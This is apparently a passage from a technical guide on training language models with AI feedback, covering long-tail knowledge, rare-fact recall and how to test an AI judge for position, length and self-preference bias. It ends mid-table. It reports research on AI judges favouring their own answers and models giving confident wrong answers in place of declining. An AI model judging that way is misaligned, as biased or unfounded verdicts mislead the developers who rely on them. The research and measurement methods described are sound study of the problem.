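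In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly a model's recall of an answer depends on the number of training documents that could have taught it that answer. They counted these documents using entity linking, in which software matches each mention of a person, place or thing to an entry in a database. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, however each document words the connection. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

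The counts are rough. The researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained something relevant, and 40% contained nothing useful.

Even so, accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The rare questions were not simply harder, since on Natural Questions, a second benchmark, people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

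To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of English web text. They then chose 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted all the documents relevant to those questions and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those that had few, most of which the first model had already answered wrongly.

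The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also had 30% less training. Part of the fall may have happened because the model was weaker in general. Deleting the same number of unrelated documents would have shown how large that part was.

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to learn rare facts. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size ($R^2=0.98$). By extending that line to human accuracy, they estimated that a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters, nearly six million times as many as the largest BLOOM model. The paper's introduction gives $10^{15}$ instead, and the thousandfold difference suggests that both figures are very rough. The estimate also extrapolates from BLOOM models that differed in size by a factor of only about 300, and it assumes that developers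 would keep training larger models in the same way.

Collecting more text looked little better, as the researchers judged that five times as much data would usually bring only small gains. The same facts also tend to be rare in different collections. Across five corpora, rank correlations between document counts for TriviaQA questions ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

### When the familiar answer wins

Frequency affects skills as well as facts. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on arithmetic and counted how often each number appeared in its training data. They defined the performance gap as

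$$\Delta=\mathrm{Acc}(\text{most frequent }10\%)-\mathrm{Acc}(\text{least frequent }10\%)$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the average accuracy on problems that contain those numbers. With two worked examples in the prompt, the model solved 35.9% of multiplication problems, and the gap was 77.6 percentage points. For addition, which the model did much better at 88.2%, the gap was 16.8 points.

Even the "rare" numbers in this test appeared millions of times in the training data. The gap in multiplication grew to 89.9 points when the researchers instead counted how often a number appeared near the correct answer. This suggests the model was partly recalling particular products rather than calculating them. However, frequent numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply, and the study did not retrain a model to separate the two causes.

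The average score could also hide where the model had improved. With no worked examples in the prompt, accuracy on multiplication was 5.4%, and the gap between problems with common numbers and those with rare ones was 18 points. Two examples raised accuracy by about 30 points but more than quadrupled the gap, so most of the improvement was on problems with common numbers. A developer who sees a higher average after training should check for the same pattern.

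A model may also apply a rule correctly until the rule leads to an unlikely answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Embers of Autoregression* with rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of ordinary sentences from a news site, but only 13% when some of the words had been replaced with improbable ones and the sentences then scrambled, although the decoding procedure is identical for both.

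The researchers explain the result with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\;\propto\;P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\;P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right is how well the coded text fits a possible answer. The second is the prior, the probability the model assigns to that answer before taking the coded text into account. One of McCoy and colleagues' test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Suppose the code fits "owl" 100 times better than "own", but "own" is 1,000 times more likely in that position in ordinary text. The model's odds are then ten to one in favor of "own". A model that applied the cipher perfectly would give "own" zero probability, whatever the prior. McCoy and colleagues claim only that language models' errors follow the pattern this calculation predicts, not that the models carry it out internally.

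GPT-4 wrote "own". The researchers tested it on 100 sentences in which they had replaced one word with a similar but unlikely one, and it restored the familiar word more often than it gave the correct one.

The model relies more on its prior when it is less certain of the rule. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences encoded with a shift of one letter and 76% with a shift of three, both common in online text, but only 2% with a shift of two. With a shift of ten, it turned one sentence about a university professor into the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy, which is fluent but unrelated to the input.

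A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, on some of the same tasks. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. Its lowest accuracy was nearly as high as GPT-4's highest, but how likely the sentence was still had a large effect.

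The difference between common and rare tasks shrank much more. When the task changed from forming acronyms from the first letters of words to using the second letters, GPT-4's accuracy had dropped from 76% to 3%, while o1-preview's dropped from 100% to 99.9%. A difference reappeared on harder problems, such as sorting words that all begin with the same letter into reverse alphabetical order. Because o1-preview dates from 2024, these figures are not a good guide to the size of the effect in its successors. But the test is easy to repeat on any model because a program can generate the questions and check the answers.

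### What scale, reasoning and search have changed

Larger models now store many facts that earlier ones missed, but they can't always recall them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the passage leading up to a fact and asked it to continue the text or answer a question about what came next. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage. Two followed the direction of the original text and two reversed it, for example by going from the concert hall to the band instead of from the band to the hall.

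GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning, and 11% to 12% with reasoning. The definitions explain some of this gap between storage and recall, since a fact counted as stored after one success out of two, but recall required success on all four questions. The definitions matter less when comparing popular facts with rare ones, because both had to meet the same standard. The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

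| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular pages | Rarely visited pages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

Even with reasoning, the model could store and recall about 79% of the facts from rarely visited pages, compared with 95% of those from popular ones (the first row multiplied by the last).

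This result is much better than would be expected from Kandpal and colleagues' extrapolation, but the two studies define rarity differently. A fact on a little-read Wikipedia page may still appear in hundreds of training documents. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts, so the findings may not apply to a company's internal procedures or local case law.

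Increasing model size alone improved storage more than recall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters reduced the share of facts that were neither stored nor known from 85% to 23%. The share that the models stored but could not recall grew with model size, peaking at 33% with reasoning and 40% without.

Reasoning helps even when a question requires only one fact. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 100 answers to each question from models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model and dataset they tried, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Letting the policy reason before it answers can therefore give the judge more correct answers to reward from the same number of samples.

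Part of the benefit of reasoning came from the extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Recalling related facts also helped. For example, the model misidentified the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning but answered correctly after listing the earlier kings.

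Invented facts in the reasoning made a wrong answer more likely. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact the model recalled was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions would produce errors in both the recalled facts and the answer, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question, and the attempts with false facts still did worse. Choosing only attempts whose facts were all correct would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%, but identifying them required a web search for each fact.

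On a broader test of factual recall, models have improved rapidly, but the leading one still fails on about a third of the questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of factual questions from economically important fields, on which the best models, Grok 4 and GPT-5, answered 39% correctly. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the benchmark, suggested that Grok 4's size might explain its strong result, since Elon Musk had said that it has 3 trillion parameters. In a later version of the company's standings, GPT-5.5 was first with 57%. In the most recent version, which includes the Gemini 4 models, Claude Fable 5.1 is first with 68%. The overall scores don't separate rare facts from common ones.

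The benchmark also measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined. This hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. GPT-5's rate was 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but its rate was 26%, so it was wrong on about 22%. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to compare models, because a model that answers more questions correctly can also give more wrong answers.

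Search addresses missing knowledge more directly than increasing model size or adding reasoning, because the answer no longer has to be in the parameters. Kandpal and colleagues gave models from the GPT-Neo family the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, and the models did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people also did. This was a best case, because the researchers had picked the right paragraph themselves.

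In a more realistic test, the model received the top three paragraphs found by BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the question. Accuracy improved for facts of every frequency, most of all for rare ones. But BM25 was slightly worse at finding documents about rare facts, and searching cannot help when the collection has no relevant document.

In a more recent experiment, Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check facts that the same model had recalled without it. People reviewed a small sample and found almost all of the model's verdicts correct, excluding cases in which it declined to give one. Search can thus expose false statements that a model makes from memory, but it doesn't put the missing knowledge into the policy's parameters. A developer who lets the policy search during training should provide the same search in deployment,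 or measure separately how the policy performs without it.

### How to locate thin subjects

The methods below differ in the resources and access they require. A developer can use those that need fewer resources to choose subjects for testing, but should base decisions on questions with known answers.

1. **List the likely candidates.** Badhe and colleagues group rare knowledge by language, culture, specialist field and time. For each intended use, write down the less common languages and dialects, the regions and customs involved, the specialist topics, and anything that is either very recent or old and seldom discussed. Divide broad subjects into narrower ones. The survey notes that models can do well on bar examinations yet invent answers about local statutes, so a single score for "law" would hide the weakness.

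2. **Count documents if the training corpus is open.** Take some typical questions and count the documents that mention both the main entity in the question and the one in the answer. Counting only one of them can mislead. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, Kandpal and colleagues found that such single counts no longer predicted accuracy. Read a sample of the documents as well. If only a third contain the answer, as in that study, a count of 30 means about ten useful documents. A count of zero may mean only that the software failed to recognise a name. If the corpus is closed, an open one can serve as a rough substitute, since English-language collections tend to neglect the same facts. This reasoning doesn't extend to private documents or to other languages.

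3. **Otherwise, use popularity as a first guess.** Wikipedia page views are easy to obtain and, in Calderon and colleagues' data, separated facts that models recalled well from those they recalled badly. But page views reflect readers' current interest rather than the amount of text in the training data. A film released last month may have millions of views and no training documents, while a famous person's page contains many obscure facts. Popularity also says nothing about skills such as drafting a contract.

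4. **Check whether the answers are consistent.** Ask each question in several wordings, sample a few answers to each and record how often they agree. Add a reversed version where one exists. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of rewording on accuracy, but GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when they asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Agreement between two wordings is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, and agreement between the two directions is somewhat stronger.

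5. **Test the model on questions with known answers.** Have someone who knows the subject write at least 50 questions for each candidate, half on common matters and half on rare ones, and compare accuracy on the two halves. With 50 questions, a score of 60% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, and with 200 by about 7, so use more questions where the decision is close. Allow the model to decline, and count wrong answers separately from refusals. For any task that follows a rule, include cases in which the correct answer is unusual, such as a count of 29 where people more often write 30.

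The consistency check fails when a model is consistently wrong. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, and gives the same answer every time on 36 of those and on 30 of the 60 it gets wrong. It is then correct on only 36 of the 66 questions it answers consistently, or 55%, and on four of the 34 where its answers vary. Inconsistency is therefore a good sign that the model knows too little about a subject, but consistency is only weak evidence that it knows enough. A strong prior can make a model repeat the same error, and training that rewards agreement would reinforce it.

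Tests with known answers can also overstate what a model knows. Questions are easiest to write where good references exist, and those are usually the parts of a subject on which the model saw the most text. Questions copied from the web may have been in its training data. In multiple-choice tests, the model may recognise an answer that it could not have produced. In Calderon and colleagues' study, the model did worse on reversed questions, but not when it could choose the answer from a list.

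Sampling settings can cause the opposite error. Many systems discard the least probable tokens at each step to keep the text coherent, and Badhe and colleagues note that the correct token for a rare fact is often among them. Turning this truncation off for one run will show whether the model could have produced the answer.

When a model turns out to know too little about a subject, asking the failed questions again in three ways helps to identify the cause: with reasoning switched on, with a passage that leads up to the fact without stating it, and with a document that contains the answer.

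| Result on the failed questions | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with reasoning | The model stores the fact but can't reach it directly | Let the policy reason before it answers |
| Correct only after the leading passage | The model stores the fact but reasoning doesn't retrieve it | Add training questions that ask for the fact in several ways and directions |
| Correct only with the document | The knowledge is missing | Provide search, or train on documents about the subject |
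| Wrong even with the document | The model lacks the skill or misunderstands the question | Obtain worked examples from people or a stronger model |
| Correct only when the answer is a familiar one | The prior overrides the rule | Check the answers with a program and train on unusual cases |

Calderon and colleagues' results show why it is worth separating stored facts from missing ones. In models built for reasoning, turning reasoning on recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model had stored but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of those it had not stored. Running their full set of questions on a frontier model cost about $500, and a developer checking a few dozen subjects could use far fewer questions.

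## Choosing the judge and testing it for bias

The judge can be the policy itself, a sibling (another model from the same family) or a stronger model. Using the policy requires running only one model but adds no outside knowledge. A larger sibling may have more knowledge, though it has usually been trained on similar data. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels of judges, also cites research in which judges favoured models from their own family and models that behave like them. A stronger model catches more mistakes but costs more per verdict, and a developer with access to one could skip the feedback and train the policy on the stronger model's answers.

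### What a stronger judge adds

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, compared using a stronger model to judge answers with using it to write them. They trained several open base models on prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations in which GPT-3.5 had written the answers. In the usual procedure, they fine-tuned a model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, GPT-4 chose between an answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the fine-tuned model, and the researchers trained the model on those choices with DPO. In the alternative, they fine-tuned the base model on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts and used no feedback.

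Adding the feedback to fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers raised win rates on AlpacaEval, sometimes by 10 points or more. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the fine-tuning answers and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in GPT-4's place. The researchers concluded that virtually all the gain from feedback came from using a judge stronger than the model that wrote the fine-tuning data.

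GPT-4 both gave the feedback and scored the final test, which should have helped the policies trained on its feedback. They still did not win, which makes the result more convincing. However, no independent judge checked the ranking, so both methods may have gained partly by producing the kind of answers GPT-4 scores highly.

One explanation comes from the paper's simulation, which has 100 possible answers ranked by quality. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. Feedback improved the student but left it well below the teacher, because the student rarely sampled an answer good enough to reward. Copying the teacher avoids this problem. Feedback could work better than copying if the student sometimes produced better answers than the teacher.

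Learning from feedback can work without a stronger judge. Lee and colleagues' policy for helpful dialogue improved even though its judge was the same model as the initial policy. A developer in that position has no better model to copy. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) also reports that training a model only to verify its answers made it significantly better at producing them. That experiment did not compare this training with copying a stronger model, so Sharma and colleagues' result is still a good reason to make that comparison. The copying baseline often takes little compute, since a teacher writes only one answer, while a judge has to read two whole answers to compare them.

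### Judging has to be easier than answering

A policy can learn from its own verdicts only if it recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied a procedure in which a model scores its own answers, filters or reweights them by score and trains on the result. The generation–verification gap is the average quality of the answers after this selection minus their average quality before it:

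$$\mathrm{gap}=J(\pi_w)-J(\pi),\qquad \pi_w(y\mid x)\propto w(x,y)\,\pi(y\mid x)$$

Here $J$ is average quality by an outside standard, such as known correct answers, and $w$ is the weight that the model's own score gives to an answer. If the judge simply accepts or rejects answers, the gap depends on three numbers. These are the policy's accuracy $p$, the share $t$ of correct answers that the judge accepts, and its false-positive rate $f$, the share of wrong answers that it accepts:

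$$\mathrm{gap}=\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}-p$$

Suppose the policy is right 40% of the time and the judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Then 64% of the accepted answers are correct, so the gap between their accuracy and the policy's is 24 points. If the judge accepts 80% of wrong answers too, the gap is zero, even though it still accepts as many correct answers as before. If it accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, the gap is negative and the selected data are worse than a random sample of the policy's answers.

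A developer can measure the gap by sampling several answers to each of a few hundred questions with known answers, having the judge score them, and comparing the accuracy of the answers it would keep with the accuracy of all of them. This requires no training, and every candidate judge can score the same answers. If accuracy rises from 40% to 44% when the policy judges its own answers, and to 55% when a larger model from the same family judges them, the larger model is probably worth the extra compute.

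Song and colleagues found that the gap, when measured relative to the room left for improvement, grew with pretraining compute. On GSM8K, the gap varied with model size and was negative for some models. It was largely absent on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

A model's ability to judge answers can develop separately from its ability to produce them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to tell correct answers from wrong ones while its probability of producing a correct one rises by at most a constant factor. The paper tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find, and a model based on Pythia-1B learned to check them without learning to find them.

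*Learning to Self-Verify* found that making a model better at answering did not by itself make it better at checking its answers, even on the same task. The gap between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them can therefore shrink as the model gets better at answering, so the developer should measure it again on the updated model's answers.

A judge with a large gap may still be biased. It can select both correct answers and long answers more often, and training then rewards both.

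### Position

Position bias is a tendency to favour the answer in a particular place, usually the first or the second. Showing a judge each pair of answers in both orders reveals it. Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs this way and chooses the same answer both times in 140 of them. In 45 of the other 60 pairs, it picks whichever answer comes first, and in 15 it picks whichever comes second. If it were choosing at random in those 60 pairs, they would split about evenly, with 30 in each group, give or take 8, so this judge favours the first position.

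The usual remedy is to run every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and treat contradictory verdicts as a draw, as Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) did in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*. This doubles the number of judgments and leaves fewer pairs to train on, and for some judges very few remain. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, gave 20 models pairs of answers of about equal quality. They designated one answer in each pair as the target and counted how often the judge chose it in both orders. A perfectly consistent judge would do so about half the time. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from Meituan, did so 43% of the time, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did so only 0.7% of the time because its choice almost always changed when the order was swapped.

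### Length

Longer answers are often better, so a judge that prefers them is not necessarily biased. A test for length bias has to vary length while holding quality constant, or compare the judge's preferences with people's.

Saito and colleagues first had GPT-4 compare answers that one model had written to the same creative prompts. When the answers differed greatly in length, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer one, but the longer answers may have been better. They then compared GPT-4's choices with human choices from a dataset. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had preferred the longer answer, but much less often with people who had preferred the shorter one. Their measure of bias compares these two rates of agreement and is zero when they are equal. It was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. Both models are obsolete, but the method works on any judge. Its weakness is that people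 in the dataset also tended to choose longer answers, so a judge that always agreed with them would score zero and still reward length.

A stricter test is to take 100 answers, write a longer version of each that adds no information, and show the judge each pair in both orders. Any consistent preference for the padded version is an error. Saito and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that padded answers by repeating items in a list. GPT-4 failed less than 10% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model failed more than 90% of the time. But a judge that detects repetition may still overvalue minor detail, so the test set should also include different answers of unequal length that experts rate as equally good.

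Current judges seem to rely on length more than people do, at least when rating how wordy an answer is. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' verbosity ratings correlated with text length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. This does not show that the judges rated longer answers as better.

A fixed penalty per word is a poor correction, because GPT-4's preference for longer answers varied in strength between questions in Saito and colleagues' data. It is safer to choose preference pairs whose answers are within about 10% of each other in length. The developer should keep some unmatched pairs for questions that need a long answer, and have people or a program check the judge's verdicts on them.

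### Preference for its own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. Testing for it requires human ratings or checkable answers as a reference, because a judge may pick its own answers often simply because they are better. The following table is invented. Each judge compares its own answers with another model's on 200 questions, seeing each pair in both orders and without model names, and experts decide which answer is better.

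| Invented example | Judge chose its own answer | Its own answer was better | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70% | 68% | +2 points |
| Judge B | 60% | 45% | +15 points |
| Judge C | 48% | 55% | −7 points |

Judge A has the highest raw preference for its own answers but almost no bias. Judge B chose its own answer on 44 of the 110 questions where that answer was worse, and rejected it on 14 of the 90 where it was better. The difference is 30 of 200 questions, which gives Judge B a bias of 15 points. With samples of this size, a difference of less than about 8 points may be due to chance, so Judge C's result is inconclusive.

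Even Judge B's 15 points may not be self-preference, because those 110 questions might be so hard for it to judge that it would accept a bad answer from any model. One way to check is to replace its own worse answers with equally bad ones from a third model. If Judge B chooses the third model's answers on 33 of the 110 questions, only 11 of the times it chose its own worse answers are evidence of self-preference.

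### How much of the effect is real

Researchers disagree about how much self-preference survives this control. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, applied it to four earlier experiments with 16 models. They took questions on which the judge's own answer had lost to a reference answer, and found other models' answers that had lost to the same reference. They then measured how much more often the judge voted for its own losing answer than for the other models' losing answers. The table shows four of their results. The middle column is the first column minus the last.

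| Judge and test | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for other models' worse answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU (multiple choice) | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| GPT-4, XSum (news summaries) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method measured. The bias disappeared or reversed in 44% of the experiments, and the results of half of the experiments were no longer statistically significant.

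The average reduction in bias is a poor guide to any particular judge, because it includes judges whose preference reversed. On the mathematics test MATH-500, the average reduction was 98.8%, but Qwen2.5-72B still voted for its own wrong answers 20 percentage points more often than for other models', although there were only 20 such answers. Larger models tended to keep more of the bias, and developers are most likely to choose them as judges.

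Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found a strong effect even where a program could settle every verdict. They turned the hidden tests of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, into yes-or-no criteria, and asked 12 judges whether each program would pass. Their measure is a ratio of false-positive rates:

$$R=\frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

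A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5's ratio was 20, and most of the other judges' ratios were also significantly above 1. But a ratio can be large even when both rates are small. A judge that passes 0.5% of other models' failures and 10% of its own would also have a ratio of 20. Overall, GPT-5 got 97% of its verdicts right. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly above it.

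A model that programs better makes subtler mistakes, and any judge could find these harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero in the easiest. For GPT-oss-120B, a smaller OpenAI model, the ratio fell from 6.0 overall to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain much of its apparent bias.

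The direction of the bias also varies between models. Of the 20 models that Yang, Hu and colleagues tested, eight favoured their own answers over others of equal quality, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both presentation orders 74% of the time, 31 percentage points above its baseline for answers it had not written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19% of the time, 23 points below its baseline. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged which answers were equal in quality, and human experts agreed with their classification for 79.8% of pairs in a deliberately difficult sample.

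The researchers intended their baseline to remove general tastes in style and length, but it cannot do so fully. Each answer in a baseline pair is as likely to be the target as the other, so a judge that always prefers the longer one scores about 50% whatever the lengths. If that judge also writes the longest answers, it chooses its own every time, and the method records a taste for length as self-preference. A regression on several hundred comparisons of known quality can separate the two:

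$$\log\frac{P(\text{A chosen})}{P(\text{B chosen})}=a+b\,\Delta q+c\,\log\frac{L_A}{L_B}+d\,s$$

Answer A is the one shown first, $\Delta q$ is how much better it is than B, and $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the two answers' lengths. $s$ is 1 if the judge wrote A, −1 if it wrote B and 0 if it wrote neither. After fitting, $a$ measures position bias, $c$ measures length bias and $d$ measures self-preference. The estimates are reliable only if the data include pairs in which the judge's own answer is shorter.

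A judge that doesn't know who wrote a text may still favour its own work because of its style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style by having each of ten models pick 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7, and seven of the ten gave their own higher average scores. The researchers then controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that put more than four-fifths of their ratings on two adjacent scores. After these adjustments, the advantage for a model's own selections was 0.003 points.

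Labels alone brought a bias back. When the prompt called a selection the judge's own, the judge scored it about 0.4 points higher than when the prompt attributed it to another language model, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges showed this effect.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, however, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. This is compatible with the earlier result if answers carry a recognisable or familiar style that remains after the names are gone. The medical result is weaker evidence of error, though, because the outside judges were also models and may sometimes have been wrong where the model that wrote the answer was right.

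The evidence suggests that uncontrolled tests exaggerate self-preference, often severely, but that some strong judges have a real bias that a developer cannot predict from another model's results.

How much self-preference matters for training depends on what the judge compares. Saito and colleagues point out that it has less effect in RLAIF when every answer comes from the same policy. It matters more when the preference pairs include another model's answers (as in Sharma and colleagues' procedure), when training keeps every answer above a fixed score, or when the judge compares the finished policy with a competitor. A judge that accepts wrong answers from every model is harmful even without self-preference. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B voted for other models' worse answers 43% of the time, which would be a serious problem in training by itself.

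### Remedies for a biased judge

The easiest remedies are to remove model names from the judge's prompt and to let a program check whatever it can, such as word counts or whether code runs. Detailed criteria help less than one might expect. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference persisted with objective criteria, and in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, removing the rubric did not weaken it. On HealthBench, whose medical criteria are often subjective, GPT-5 favoured its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100 relative to a majority vote of five judges. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were more vulnerable to this bias than those about accuracy.

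A judge's bias depends partly on whether it compares answers or scores them one at a time, but studies disagree about which format is less biased. Yang, Hu and colleagues asked judges to choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices. This reduced bias by an average of 31.5% compared with scoring each answer independently. Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges compared two answers than when they scored one. Splitting the decision into five may matter more than comparing the answers, but a developer should test both formats on the chosen judge.

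Asking the judge to reason first does not reliably reduce self-preference. In controlled tests by Roytburg and colleagues, it helped in some cases but increased self-preference for Qwen models. A panel of judges from different model families is more dependable. Majority votes from five judges lowered self-preference on IFEval and matched or improved accuracy, more because the panel included good judges than because it was varied. Some bias remained, and a majority vote cannot correct a preference that most of the panel shares.

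Discarding criteria on which the judges disagree also reduced self-preference. But judges disagree most on hard cases, so the developer should have people decide some of those instead of dropping them all.

After applying any remedy, developers should measure the generation–verification gap again along with the three biases, because a judge that chooses at random has no position, length or self-preference bias but is useless for training. Yang, Hu and colleagues therefore called a judge objective only if it chose correctly on at least 80% of pairs that differed by 2.5 points or more on a ten-point scale. That is a low bar for training, where the answers being compared come from one policy and are usually much closer in quality.

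## Testing the judge on subjects with little training data

A judge that is accurate on average can still be unreliable on subjects that its training data barely covered. Those subjects usually make up a small part of a test set, so mistakes on them hardly change the average. A developer therefore has to test the judge on those subjects separately.

A judge that lacks the fact needed to settle a question still returns a verdict, based only on features of the answer such as how confident it sounds or how closely it resembles familiar text. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people have marked the errors. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not allow an estimate, although one of them gave a range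 of prices per square foot. A judge that saw only this careful-sounding answer found no error in three separate runs. It flagged the error once the researchers also showed it the passages. A judge can miss an error in the same way when the fact it needs is missing from its parameters.

### Ignorance and shared error

When a judge lacks knowledge of a subject, its verdicts may be uninformative, and selecting answers by them leaves accuracy unchanged. The verdicts may also be misleading, and selecting by them then lowers accuracy.

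Suppose the policy answers 20% of the questions on a subject correctly, gives one common wrong answer 50% of the time and gives other wrong answers 30% of the time. The judge has learned the same error, so it accepts the common wrong answer 90% of the time and everything else 30% of the time. Out of 100 answers it accepts 60, of which 45 repeat the common error and only 6 are correct. Accuracy is therefore 10% among the accepted answers, compared with 20% among all answers, and training on the accepted ones would strengthen the error.

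A judge and a policy that learned from similar text are likely to share errors, and using a different model as judge doesn't rule this out. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 wrong verdicts on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, by a decision model, which is a model specialised in choosing between fixed options. Three general language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the physicians' labels, because a wrong label makes every correct judge look wrong. Still, a panel of judges offers less protection than its size suggests. On tasks scored on a scale, the median of the three language models matched another decision model's answer on 82 of the 84 errors it had made with high confidence.

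### Grading questions the judge can't answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether a model can grade answers to questions it cannot answer itself. They took 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models, and had business and finance experts write 160 new ones, which took about an hour each. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three analysts with finance degrees marked every answer against the correct solution, and the researchers discarded the 13% of cases that the analysts left unsettled.

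Five of the models then acted as judges. In one test, a judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and had to choose between them. It received either no reference answer, one that it had written itself, or the human-written one. The researchers measured agreement with the analysts by Cohen's κ:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, so κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows three of the judges, with separate rows for questions the judge had answered correctly and questions it had not.

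| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
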